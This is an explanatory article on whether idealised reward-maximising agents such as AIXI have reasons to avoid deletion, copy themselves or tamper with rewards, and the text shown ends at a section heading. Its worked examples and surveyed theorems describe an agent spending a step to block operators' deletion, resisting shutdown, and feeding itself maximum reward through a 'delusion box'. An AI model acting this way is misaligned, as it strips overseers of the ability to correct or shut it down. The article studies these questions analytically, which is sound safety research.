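# Self-preservation and copying in reward-maximising agents

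## What are reward, discounting, deletion and copying for an artificial agent?

An artificial agent is a program that chooses its actions based on what it observes in its environment. Much of the theory of such agents comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science in which the designer supplies a numerical reward instead of specifying the right behaviour. The reward is high when things go well, and the agent looks for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Because the agent is software, somebody can also delete it, pause it, move it to another machine or copy it. Each of these operations can change how much reward the agent later collects, so an agent that plans ahead may prefer some of them to others, and may act on that preference when it can influence what happens.

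Most of the mathematical work on those preferences uses only a few terms and builds on AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000.

### Reward, policy and value

At each step, the agent performs an action, and the environment then returns an observation, such as a camera image or a line of text, and a reward, which is a single number. Rewards can be rare. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives the example of a chess player that receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The reward comes from outside the agent, which can influence it through its actions but cannot set it directly.

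An agent's history is the record of all its actions, observations and rewards so far, and a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history. In the formal work, the agent is simply its policy. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines the agent as a function that takes a history and returns an action.

To compare policies, one needs a way to add up the rewards that each would bring. The usual sum is

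V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. V is the value. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1, and it shrinks the weight of a reward once for every step that separates it from the present. Where the outcome is uncertain, V is an expected value: each possible stream of rewards counts in proportion to its probability. A reward maximiser is an agent that picks the action with the highest V.

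Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step forever. The value of this stream is V = 1 + γ + γ² + …. After the first step the agent faces the same endless stream, discounted by a factor of γ, so V = 1 + γV and hence V = 1/(1−γ). This is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The rewards are the same in both cases, but a higher γ gives more weight to later ones. The first ten steps supply about 65% of the total at γ = 0.9 and less than 10% at γ = 0.99.

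If γ were 1, the sum would be infinite, and so would the sum for an agent that earns 2 per step, so there would be no way to rank the two. A γ below 1 keeps the total finite as long as the rewards themselves have a limit. The number γ can also be read as the probability that the process continues after each step. An agent that did not discount, but faced a 1−γ chance of the process stopping after each step (one in ten when γ is 0.9), would have the same expected total, V.

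The discount factor γ can change what the agent does. Suppose the same agent, which earns 1 per step, can give up one step's reward to overhaul its equipment and then earn 2 per step forever. The overhaul is worth 2γ/(1−γ) and carrying on is worth 1/(1−γ), so the overhaul is the better choice whenever γ is above one half. At γ = 0.9 the values are 18 and 10, so the agent overhauls its equipment. At γ = 0.4 they are about 1.3 and 1.7, so it leaves the equipment alone. Each choice is optimal for its discount factor. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that the trade-off between near and distant rewards has no unique best solution for tasks without an end, so somebody has to choose a discounting scheme.

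Papers differ slightly in how they discount and add up rewards. Martin and colleagues allow any discount schedule and divide the discounted sum by the total weight of the remaining steps, so an agent that earns 1 per step forever has a value of 1 whatever its discount. This division does not change how actions rank at any given moment. Hutter's simplest version of AIXI does not discount, and adds up rewards over a fixed, finite lifetime.

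### AIMU and AIXI

Two ideal agents recur in this literature, and they differ in what they know about their environment. AIMU (also written AIμ, where μ stands for the true environment) knows from the start how its environment works. It may still face chance, like a gambler who knows the odds of every game, but it has nothing to learn. It computes the value of each policy and follows the best one.

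AIXI treats every environment that a computer program could simulate as a hypothesis about the one it is in. It favours simpler hypotheses by giving a program of length ℓ bits a starting weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. As its history grows, AIXI discards the programs that would have produced something other than what it has seen. It then predicts what each course of action would bring by taking a weighted average over the remaining programs. Environments with an element of chance are included as mixtures of deterministic programs.

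Suppose that only two programs still fit the history, one 5 bits long and the other 8 (real ones would be far longer). Their weights are 1/32 and 1/256, so AIXI gives the shorter one 8 times as much weight. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 per step for ever is worth 10. An action that leads to this reward under the shorter program and to nothing under the longer one is therefore worth 8/9 of 10, or about 8.9. AIXI would instead choose an action that brings 0.9 per step under both programs, which is worth 9. An action that showed which program was right could be worth even more, because the agent would choose better afterwards. AIXI therefore explores when doing so raises its expected discounted reward, and needs no separate bonus for curiosity.

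According to Genewein and colleagues, AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments, given these weights. Another agent may well do better in a particular environment. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but programmers have built rough approximations. Hutter describes one that learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. AIXI is useful for theory because its definition is complete, so one can prove what it would do.

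AIXI is awkward to apply to deletion and copying because these happen to the machine that holds the agent. AIXI considers only environments that a program can simulate, and no program can simulate AIXI itself, so, as Genewein and colleagues note, it cannot consider itself part of the world it acts in. (They also report a 2025 extension of the theory that places the agent inside its environment.) The formal work avoids this problem by treating deletion and copying as responses from the environment. The agent performs an ordinary action, the environment responds by deleting or copying it, and the agent only has to predict what rewards will follow.

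### Five operations on a running agent

A running agent consists of a program, a memory that holds its history, and the hardware they run on. Operations such as deletion and copying affect these parts differently.

| Operation | The first machine afterwards | A second machine afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Empty | Plays no part |
| Pausing | Holds the program and memory, inactive | Plays no part |
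| Moving | Empty | Runs the agent with its memory intact |
| Copying | Runs the agent | Runs the agent with the same memory |
| Copying, then deleting the original | Runs the agent for a while, then empty | Runs the agent with the same memory |

Deletion is the permanent end of the running process and its memory, so the agent receives no further observations and takes no further actions. A backup is a stored copy that is not running but that someone could start later. If one exists, erasing the running process destroys only what the agent has experienced since the backup was made, and whether this counts as deleting the agent is debatable. For a language model that serves many users at once, "deleting the model" could also mean either ending one conversation or erasing the stored parameters from which every conversation starts.

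A pause stops the loop but leaves everything in place. The agent takes no steps during the pause, so from its perspective the first observation afterwards directly follows the last one before. Whether the pause reduces the agent's discounted reward depends partly on whether discounting is based on the agent's own steps or on clock time. This distinction doesn't matter in simple models, where the two are the same.

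Moving an agent is easy to confuse with copying it and then deleting the original, because both start with one agent on the first machine and end with one agent on the second. Orseau (2014), in *The Multi-Slot Framework*, distinguishes them by the order of events. In a move, which he calls cut and paste, the first machine stops the process, sends its memory and erases its own store before the second machine starts the agent, so two agents never run at once. In copying and then deleting, both machines run the agent for at least one step before the first is wiped. During that interval there are two processes with the same past. If the policy is deterministic, they act alike as long as they observe the same things, and they can diverge once their observations differ. Orseau compares the two procedures to the teleporters of philosophical thought experiments, which scan a traveller, build a duplicate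 elsewhere and destroy the original, and notes that the technology already exists for a robot with an identical spare body.

The five operations are easy for software because a program and its memory are data. Genewein and colleagues list the consequences among the advantages of digital over biological intelligence. The same system can run on any sufficiently powerful computer, and may even change computers while running. Its operators can halt it for as long as they like and then resume it. They can also copy it without loss, including what it has learned and experienced as well as its code, whereas human twins share their DNA but not their memories. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, says that duplicating a software mind takes only the memory to store it and the computing power to run it, unless copyright law or copy protection prevents it. This can still be expensive for a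 large system, but the copy doesn't have to learn everything again.

Whoever administers the machines can do all five things with a few commands, but an agent running on those machines may have no access to its own files and no way to rent a server. The theory mostly assumes that some available action leads to the copy or the deletion, and is about whether the agent would take it.

### Survival as an end and as a means

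People usually want to stay alive at least partly for its own sake. Philosophers call a goal of this sort final. People have an instrumental reason to want something when it helps them obtain something else, which is why most people want money. This distinction is central to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's account of machine motivation, of which *The superintelligent will* (Bostrom, 2012) is the standard statement, and it prevents a common misreading of the subject. According to a commentary on Bostrom from IEET, an institute for the ethics of emerging technologies, humans tend to treat survival as a final goal, but the situation of an AI is different.

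The sum V contains rewards and discounts but no term for being alive. If the agent that earns 1 per step has a reason to avoid deletion, that reason must come from deletion's effect on its rewards, and it might change if the rewards did. An agent with a final goal of survival, by contrast, would give up reward to keep running even where continuing brought it nothing more. Talk of fear or a will to live is therefore out of place for a pure reward maximiser. Saying that such an agent "wants to survive" is shorthand for saying that it assigns a higher value to the actions after which it goes on running.

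A designer can give an agent a stake in its own upkeep by writing that stake into the reward. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot that AIXI controls, and suggests that its reward should combine its teachers' approval with a measure of its own "well-being", such as its battery charge and the condition of its limbs. The harder and more interesting case is an agent whose reward depends on parcels or chess games and not on the agent itself.

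### How far the idealisation reaches

No system in use today is AIXI, and even the looser term "reward maximiser" is an idealisation. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, observe that AIXI's focus on reward reflected the promise of reinforcement learning, whereas developers now train frontier systems first and mainly to predict the next token (roughly, the next word) of a text. Reinforcement learning still plays an important part. But while AIXI forecasts its future reward and chooses actions accordingly, training a language model alters its parameters so that outputs that scored well become more likely. The finished model may have learned to aim at reward or at something that accompanied reward in training, or it may have learned a set of habits with no single aim.

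AIXI is a method of learning, so Genewein and colleagues argue that it should be compared with a network design together with its training procedure, rather than with the trained model that people talk to. Martin and colleagues wrote in 2016 that it would be naive to expect every agent to conform to their sketch, since the computable agents that people build may behave differently. That caution seems right. A theorem about AIMU or AIXI describes what follows if a system plans for long-run reward, but only experiments can show how closely a given trained system meets that condition.

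The idealisation allows an exact analysis of whether a reward maximiser has a reason to avoid deletion and whether it has a reason to copy itself. Answering the first question means comparing V with and without the rewards that deletion would cut off. Hutter included both questions in a 2012 list of social questions about AIXI, under the headings of suicide and replication. He gave one-line guesses at the answers and remarked that many of the questions on the list were "essentially unexplored".

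The third is less obvious, and the second depends on it. With one agent, r₁ in the formula can only mean the reward that agent will receive at the next step. Once there are two processes with the same memory, one earning 1 and the other 0, r₁ is ambiguous. It could be the reward of the process on the original machine or some average of the two, and the mathematics of AIXI does not determine which. Somebody has to specify whose reward counts before the agent has any value to maximise.

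## Does a reward maximiser have a reason to avoid being deleted?

A reward maximiser that nobody can copy has a reason to avoid being deleted if continuing to run has a higher value for it than deletion. Writers on AI made this comparison in words, for machines with any kind of goal, before anyone worked it out for reward maximisers.

### The argument in words

The best-known version of the argument comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", including one towards self-protection. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a presentation of the paper, he points out that the robot plays no more games once somebody turns it off or destroys it. Actions that let this happen therefore have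 very low utility by the robot's own measure, so it will try to prevent being turned off or destroyed. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016), he reports that his nine-year-old nephew could explain the one-sentence version to friends, while some members of his lecture audiences stood up red in the face to reject it.

Bostrom gave a version that does not depend on chess. An agent whose final goal extends into the future can often do more for that goal if it is still around, so it has an instrumental reason to be around. Together, the two versions rest on five premises:

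1. The agent chooses actions by their predicted effect on its goal.
2. At least part of the goal lies in the future.
3. The agent's own later actions would help to achieve it.
4. Deletion would end those actions, and nothing else would make up for the loss.
5. The agent can foresee its deletion and can do something to make it less likely.

If all five hold, the agent has a reason to do that something, though a stronger reason may outweigh it.

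By definition, a reward maximiser chooses actions by their predicted effects. Omohundro uses an argument from economics to make the same claim about AI systems in general. A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying for tickets around the same loop. By the expected utility theorem, an agent can avoid this kind of exploitation only if it behaves as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function (a numerical score for outcomes). Omohundro expects self-improving systems to find and remove their own weaknesses until they behave this way. Bostrom is more cautious about a related claim, noting that an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by holding inconsistent probabilities and may even save some effort.

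The premise that nothing else would make up for the loss can fail for an agent whose goal concerns the outside world. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two AIs with the same goal, where the less capable one may conclude that it should destroy itself and leave the goal to the other. A reward maximiser has no such reason to destroy itself, because once deleted it would receive no reward for anything the other achieved, unless the other's rewards somehow counted as its own.

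Critics have also attacked the idea that the agent can foresee its deletion. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of positions that it searches. That is true of an ordinary chess program, because no move on the board leads to a position in which somebody has switched the program off. The objection limits the argument to systems whose predictions cover whatever might switch them off, but it doesn't refute the argument, because Omohundro's robot has a model of the room as well as the board.

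None of the premises makes survival a final goal. Bostrom allows that designers could build agents that place no final value on their own survival, and claims only that such agents would still care about it instrumentally, to some degree and under a fairly wide range of conditions. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of this instrumental case: "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". Bostrom adds that preserving one particular running process may not matter much for software that can easily duplicate itself. He also finds Omohundro's word "drive" misleading because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to file one.

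Omohundro's version has a gap, however. He describes being switched off as an outcome of very low utility, but an outcome's utility is low only in comparison with the alternatives. A chess robot that is switched off gets nothing more, which is bad only if playing on would bring something better. To determine when it would, we have to assign a value to being switched off.

### Two definitions of death

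The mathematics of AIXI can already represent death, because the probabilities AIXI assigns to all the possible next inputs can add up to less than 1. In ordinary probability theory, they must add up to exactly 1. Mathematicians call a forecast that allows this shortfall a semimeasure. The shortfall arises because AIXI's hypotheses are computer programs, and some programs run forever without producing another output. AIXI cannot simply leave these programs out, because no general procedure can identify all of them in advance (this is the halting problem).

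Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies at that step. Suppose that, after some action, the agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to an input with a reward of 1 and 0.3 to an input with a reward of 0.5, and considers no other input possible. The missing 0.1 is its probability of death. This interpretation fits the formal definition of an agent as a function from histories to actions. The agent can only respond to a history that ends with an input, so if the environment returns nothing, the agent takes no further action.

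The other definition, which is closer to how a programmer might model death, has the agent enter a death state that it can never leave. In that state, it receives the same observation and the same reward at every step, whatever it does. The choice of observation doesn't matter because no action has any effect, but the reward determines how much an agent that is still alive values dying.

Theorem 5 in the paper shows that, for a reward maximiser, missing probability is equivalent to a death state with a reward of 0. The proof first adds a new possible input to the environment, a death signal with a reward of 0, and gives it exactly the missing probability. Once the signal appears, it repeats forever. In the example, the three probabilities become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which sum to 1.

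Every policy has the same value in both environments, so the best policy is the same too. Futures without the death signal have the same probabilities and rewards in both, so they contribute equally. Futures with the signal exist only in the repaired environment, and they add nothing from the signal onwards because every reward from then on is zero. In the example, the expected reward at the next step is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.75, and adding 0.1 × 0 for the death signal doesn't change it.

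An agent that forecasts with semimeasures therefore acts as if death gave zero reward, even though its designers never specified that value. It doesn't need a concept of death or of itself as something that can die, or any identifiable code that represents death. It only has to predict that its inputs may stop after certain actions. This answers part of the worry about chess programs, although the agent's model still has to cover the events that would end its rewards.

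The printed formula for value appears to contain a slip. Martin and colleagues divide the discounted sum by a total weight Γₜ, which they define as the sum of the discount weights from step 1 to step t. Their equations work only if the sum runs from step t onwards. They split the value at step t into the present reward, with weight γₜ, and everything later, with weight Γₜ₊₁. This requires Γₜ = γₜ + Γₜ₊₁, which the printed definition does not satisfy. The theorems are unaffected because they depend only on whether a value is positive, negative or zero.

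### When the agent avoids death and when it seeks it

An action that leads to certain death has a value of zero, because every possible next input has a probability of zero. Two results about AIMU, the agent that knows its environment, follow almost immediately. Both assume that at least one available action always has a nonzero value. When every action has a value of zero, the agent has no reason to prefer one to another, and the paper excludes these cases.

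Theorem 7 covers rewards that are never negative. Certain immediate death has a value of 0. By assumption, some other action has a nonzero value, which must be positive because rewards are never negative. AIMU picks the action with the highest value, so it never picks certain immediate death.

Theorem 8 covers rewards that are always negative. Certain death is still worth 0, but any action that leaves a chance of another input has a value below 0, because that input would bring a negative reward. AIMU therefore takes an action that brings certain immediate death if one is available. The proof requires strictly negative rewards because, if a reward of 0 is possible, a future of only zeros ties with death and the agent could choose either.

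These results don't establish a general will to survive, because Theorem 7 rules out only actions that kill the agent at once and with certainty. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 can earn 0.3 per step for ever, which is worth 0.3/(1−0.9) = 3. It would accept a gamble with a 50% chance of immediate death and a 50% chance of earning 1 per step for ever, because the gamble is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. It would also accept four steps at a reward of 1 followed by certain death, which is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 3.4, although an agent with a high enough γ would refuse. Both theorems also assume that the agent knows exactly which actions are deadly, whereas AIXI has to estimate the danger from its history and can get it badly wrong.

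An agent that avoids deadly actions, such as pressing its own off switch, might still do nothing when an operator reaches for the switch. It has a reason to interfere if interfering has the higher value. Suppose the operators will delete the same agent after this step. If it continues its task, it earns 0.3 and then nothing. If it instead spends the step blocking the deletion, it earns nothing during that step but can earn 0.3 per step from the next one on, which is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 now. So it blocks the deletion, provided that it can and the operators don't try again.

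When rewards can be positive or negative, neither theorem applies, and the agent's preference depends on the discounted sum of its future rewards. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), a paper about agents that accept correction and shutdown, states that if switching off brings zero reward from then on, an optimal agent declines to switch off whenever continuing has a positive value. For example, an agent might have to earn −1 per step for a while before it can earn +1 per step for ever. At γ = 0.9, the total value with six bad steps is about 0.6, so the agent carries on. With seven, the total is about −0.4, so it prefers deletion.

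*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes a failure that arises under the same condition. Suppose a person wants an agent to shut down and rewards it for each step it takes towards doing so. If the agent pursues those rewards for their own sake, they give it a reason to keep approaching shutdown indefinitely instead of shutting down. At 0.3 per step, approaching indefinitely has a total discounted value of 3, while the agent receives nothing after it shuts down.

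### Why adding a constant changes the answer

Adding the same number to every reward normally doesn't change how a reinforcement learning agent should act. But if the agent can die, shifting its rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 can change whether it should try to survive.

The agent that earns 0.3 per step assigns a value of 3 to living and 0 to deletion. If we subtract 1 from every reward it can receive, it earns −0.7 per step, and living is worth −0.7/(1−0.9) = −7. Deletion is still worth 0, because there are no rewards after deletion to subtract from. The task is the same, and so is the agent's ranking of ways to do it while alive, but the agent now seeks deletion instead of avoiding it.

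Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies if they all have the same lifetime. For example, if every policy runs for exactly five steps and γ = 0.9, subtracting 1 per step lowers each policy's value by 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561, or about 4.1. The ranking also stays the same for any other shared lifetime, including an endless one, where each policy's value falls by 10.

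Once the agent can influence how long it lives, the same subtraction lowers the value of different policies by different amounts. A policy that ends in immediate deletion loses nothing, one that ends after five steps loses about 4.1, and one that continues forever loses 10. Subtracting a constant therefore penalises each step of life, while adding one rewards it. If the penalty is large enough, the agent does best to be deleted immediately. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number has no such effect, because zero stays at zero and no value changes sign.

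The reversal disappears if we add an explicit death state to the environment and subtract 1 from its reward too. Deletion then leads to −1 per step for ever, worth −10, while living is worth −7, so living is again better by 3, as it was at the start. Martin and colleagues attribute the whole effect to the fact that an explicit death reward can shift with the other rewards, while the implicit death reward in a semimeasure is fixed at zero. They conclude that the range of rewards in effect determines how strongly a universal agent tends to preserve itself, and they suggest that designers might use this as a safety device.

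Omohundro's chess robot shows how easily a designer could set that tendency without noticing. The robot in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) has a utility function that rewards winning as many games as possible, so it rates a future in which it is unplugged and wins nothing as very bad. If the robot plays one game per step against strong opponents, wins 40% of them and never draws, then a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss gives it an expected 0.4 per game, and playing on is worth 4 at γ = 0.9. If a loss earns a reward of −1 instead, it expects 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 per game, and playing on is worth −2. The second scheme is the first one doubled, with 1 subtracted. A robot with a fixed number of games to play would choose the same moves under either scheme, but one that can be switched off would avoid being switched off under the first and welcome it under the second.

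Whether a reward maximiser has a reason to avoid deletion depends on whether its future is worth more than zero to it, a detail that often looks arbitrary. Omohundro's conclusion holds for agents that meet this condition, but Martin and colleagues show that being a reward maximiser is not enough to meet it.

### An agent that can set its own reward

Ordinary tasks give different amounts of reward at different times, so an agent's interest in survival usually competes with its interest in doing the task well. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a case in which survival is the agent's only remaining interest.

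Ring and Orseau begin with a device they call a delusion box, which sits between the environment and the agent's senses and can change whatever passes through. The agent writes the box's program. Because rewards arrive through the senses, the agent can program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. The agent doesn't need to be sure that the box exists. If p is the probability that it does and r̄ is the average reward the agent could expect without using it, Ring and Orseau show that the agent will use the box once p exceeds 1/(2−r̄), and may use it at a lower p. For an agent that would otherwise earn 0.3 per step, this threshold is about 59%.

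Whether a machine would take such a shortcut depends on what it maximises. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro compares two chess robots. One maximises a number in its memory that counts its wins, so it can increase that number without playing. The other has a utility function about real games and gains nothing by changing the counter. Ring and Orseau's reward maximiser resembles the first robot because it maximises a sum of the reward signal itself. Their goal-seeking agent also uses the box, since they define its goal in terms of its observations.

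Ring and Orseau then make the agent mortal by placing its code inside the environment, where other things can read and overwrite it. An outside computer runs whatever code it finds there. For comparison, they define a survival agent, whose only task is to keep its code unmodified. It scores 1 at each step where its code is the same as at the start, and 0 otherwise.

The argument that the reward maximiser and the survival agent are equivalent uses a deliberately simple case. The code can only be the original reward maximiser or a "simpleton", which always takes the same action, sets the box to report a reward of 0 and never changes back. The box can alter the reward without hiding the agent's other observations, so an agent that feeds itself rewards can still watch for threats. The agent also knows its environment from the start. While the original code is running, its best option is to set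 the box to report a reward of 1, which it then receives at every step. If something overwrites the code, the simpleton runs and the reward is 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact, which is also how the survival agent is scored. Both agents weight future steps in the same way, so they maximise the same sum and behave identically.

Before the agent had the box, its reward depended on parcels or chess games. With the box, it earns the maximum reward for as long as it is intact, so it can only increase its total reward by staying intact longer. It also loses more if it is deleted, because it earns more per step. In the earlier example, at γ = 0.9, an agent that earns 0.3 per step loses a value of 3 when deleted, and an agent that feeds itself 1 per step loses a value of 10.

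Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than as theorems, and the results depend heavily on the assumptions. Real tampering could leave an agent damaged but still collecting rewards, or replace it with another program that also sets the box to 1. Ring and Orseau also define survival as keeping the same code, so a machine that keeps running with altered code counts as a failure, whereas Martin and colleagues define death as the end of all inputs. The scale of the rewards matters too. If rewards ran from −1 to 0, the most the agent could feed itself would be 0 per step, the same as it would get from deletion, so it would have no reason to prefer one to the other.

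By comparison, an agent that scores points for correct predictions can use the box to feed itself predictable inputs, but this blinds it to danger, and watching for danger means making some wrong predictions. An agent that seeks knowledge doesn't use the box, because inputs it fabricated would teach it nothing about the outside world. It still has to avoid modification to keep choosing well, but staying intact is not enough for a high score, so Ring and Orseau conclude that it does not reduce to a survival agent.

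Having survival as its only aim also doesn't guarantee that an agent will behave competently. Ring and Orseau consider an environment in which one of two actions deletes the survival agent's code for one step and then restores it. After enough experience, the agent never tries that action again, so it would not find out if the action later became harmless or even useful for survival.

Hutter, by contrast, guesses that AIXI probably would not tamper with its rewards. He compares tampering to taking drugs, which would lead to death and therefore little reward in the long run. The two views are compatible because Hutter's drug shortens the agent's life and the delusion box does not. A reward maximiser would use a safe box, but it would avoid one that soon killed it unless the extra reward in the meantime were large enough.

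### Reward after death

In all these cases, the agent gets zero reward after death. Hutter considers an agent that has learned to expect a different reward. He suggests that AIXI would probably kill itself if its teachers had raised it to believe in heaven, which he takes to mean maximal reward for ever, but probably not if they had raised it to believe in hell, or minimal reward for ever.

Whether the agent prefers to die depends on the reward it expects in the death state, which can be any number. If that state is a heaven that gives 1 per step, dying is worth 10 at γ = 0.9, while living is worth 3 to an agent that earns 0.3 per step. If this agent gives heaven a probability of p and expects a reward of 0 otherwise, dying is worth 10p, so it prefers to die when p is above 0.3. An agent that already earned 1 per step would gain nothing from heaven. The death state could also be a hell that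 gives −1 per step, which makes dying worth −10. Even if the first agent's rewards all fell by 1, making living worth −7, it would still prefer to live.

Hutter's remark is a guess rather than a theorem, and it relies on AIXI coming to believe its teachers, which he also thinks likely. An agent that believes them reasons correctly about value. If its death ends all inputs, the promised rewards never arrive, and the agent has no later experience that could show it the belief was false.

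## Does the reason hold for most goals an agent might have?

A reward maximiser has a reason to avoid deletion only if its future is worth more to it than deletion, so whether it has one can vary between agents. Omohundro and Bostrom made the broader claim that agents with almost any goal would have such a reason. This claim matters most when nobody knows an agent's goal, for example because the goal emerged during training. Several authors have since tried to make the claim precise by asking what an agent would do if its goal were drawn at random from all possible goals.

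### The symmetry argument

The best-known theorems are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). Turner and colleagues model the world as a Markov decision process, with a finite set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. They keep the states and actions fixed and study which actions are best under most possible reward assignments. They treat shutdown as a death state, whose reward also varies.

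Suppose, for example, that an agent can either shut itself down or walk into a corridor and from there into one of three rooms, where it stays forever. Its discount factor γ is so close to 1 that the single step in the corridor hardly counts, and it therefore compares the reward of shutdown with the reward of the best room. If the four rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, shutdown has the 4 in six of the 24 possible orders. In the other 18, one of the rooms has the 4 and the agent avoids shutdown.

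The symmetry argument gives a similar result without listing the cases. In any order where shutdown is best, swapping the rewards of shutdown and the first room makes the first room best, so the agent avoids shutdown. Different orders remain different after the swap, so the agent avoids shutdown in at least as many orders as it chooses it. Swapping with the second or third room instead gives two more batches of the same size, and no order belongs to more than one batch. The agent therefore avoids shutdown in 18 orders and chooses it in 6.

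This is also how Turner and colleagues define "most". They take any reward function and list every version made by shuffling its rewards among the states. One action is better than another for most reward functions if, in every such list, at least as many versions favour it as favour the other. "Most" can therefore mean exactly half, and every shuffle counts equally, however odd the resulting goal. They show that, for most reward functions, an agent that maximises its average reward over an endless future does at least as well by avoiding any given terminal state, such as shutdown, as by ending up in it. If the agent has at least two other places to settle, it isn't also true that ending up in that state is at least as good for most reward functions.

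Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player. They keep the game's rules but replace its score with arbitrary reward functions. If a ghost will catch the player on the left, most reward functions favour going right, because that keeps thousands of other long-run outcomes possible. Some of those outcomes are also deaths, which count as separate outcomes because a player who dies later leaves a different final screen. The theorem therefore shows that most reward functions favour avoiding one particular death now, which is weaker than showing that they favour living as long as possible.

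This argument depends less on the agent's intelligence than one might expect. In the example, an agent that picked one of the four final states at random would also avoid shutdown 3 times in 4. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli grant that trained agents may not be even approximately optimal, and they extend the theory to decision-makers ranging from optimal to random.

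### Why the agent has to be patient

The figure of 3 in 4 leaves out the corridor's reward, which is reasonable only for a patient agent. At γ = 0 the agent maximises only its next reward, so it compares the rewards for shutdown and the corridor, and avoids shutdown half the time.

If we draw every reward evenly from between 0 and 1, we can work out the cases in between. Let d be the reward of shutdown, h the reward of the corridor and M the reward of the best room. Multiplying both values by 1−γ, which doesn't affect the comparison, makes shutdown worth d and survival worth (1−γ)h + γM. The probability that d falls below any given number between 0 and 1 is that number itself, so the probability of survival is the average of (1−γ)h + γM. The average of h is 1/2, and the average of the largest of three draws is 3/4. The agent therefore avoids shutdown with probability

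(1−γ)/2 + 3γ/4 = 1/2 + γ/4

which is 72.5% at γ = 0.9 and approaches 75% as γ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues have a theorem that holds at every γ, but it requires the options after one action to contain an exact copy of the options after the other, including their timing. They describe this condition as hard to satisfy. Their shutdown result needs much less symmetry but covers only the limiting case of γ = 1. An agent's "power" is roughly the value it could achieve on average across many different goals. They prove that an action that strictly increases power in the limiting case also does so for γ close enough to 1, but leave it to future work to prove a similar result about which action is best.

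The action that leaves an agent more options is not always the best one. In another of their examples, one action gives the agent more power (3/4 compared with 2/3), but the other is best with probability 2/3, because going through the more powerful position is a detour for most goals.

### What reward does deletion bring?

In the corridor example, an agent may happen to want to be off, just as it may want to be in the second room. But Martin and colleagues showed that deletion counts as a reward of exactly 0 for an agent whose inputs stop at death. The answer changes if we fix the reward of deletion at 0 and draw only the rooms' rewards at random.

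| Reward of deletion | Rewards of the rooms | Chance of survival, 3 rooms | Chance of survival, 10 rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn like the others | Any continuous distribution | 3 in 4 | 10 in 11 |
| Fixed at 0 | Evenly from 0 to 1 | Always | Always |
| Fixed at 0 | Evenly from −1 to 1 | 7 in 8 | 1,023 in 1,024 |
| Fixed at 0 | Evenly from −1 to 0 | Never | Never |

If rewards range from 0 to 1, at least one room is certain to be better than deletion. If they range from −1 to 1, each of the three rooms has an even chance of being worse than deletion. The agent chooses deletion only if all three are worse, which happens one time in eight.

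The first row holds for any continuous distribution because deletion's reward is drawn from the same distribution as the rooms' rewards. This makes the theorem very general, but it leaves out the case where deletion's reward is fixed at 0. If each room then independently has a probability q of a negative reward, the chance of survival is 1 − q³. At q = 0.9 this is only 27%, so the agent would usually choose deletion even though three of its four options let it survive.

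The value an agent should give to its own deletion depends on what its goal is about. For a pure reward maximiser, 0 is the natural choice. An agent whose goal is to have as many trees as possible in a forest can compare the forest with and without its help, and its deletion might lead to more trees or fewer. For goals like this, it makes more sense to treat the value of deletion as unknown than to fix it at 0.

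### How many states should count?

The figure of 3 in 4 also depends on counting shutdown as one state and the rooms as three. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) challenges this with an example called Dreamland, a large network of states that replaces the shutdown state. The agent can move between these states but never leave the network, and each state is a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. With nine dream states and three rooms, a very patient agent goes to Dreamland 9 times in 12.

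Thorstad offers defenders of the theorem two responses. They can accept the result, but then designers could make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the dreams are much alike and value them about equally. Dreamland is then hardly different from a single shutdown state, and the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

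The second response seems right. The count should include only outcomes that can have different rewards under the agent's goal, and that number can't be derived from the theorem. If deletion always brings a reward of 0, the problem disappears, because splitting deletion into nine states leaves the reward at 0 in each of them.

### Is a bias towards options a bias towards survival?

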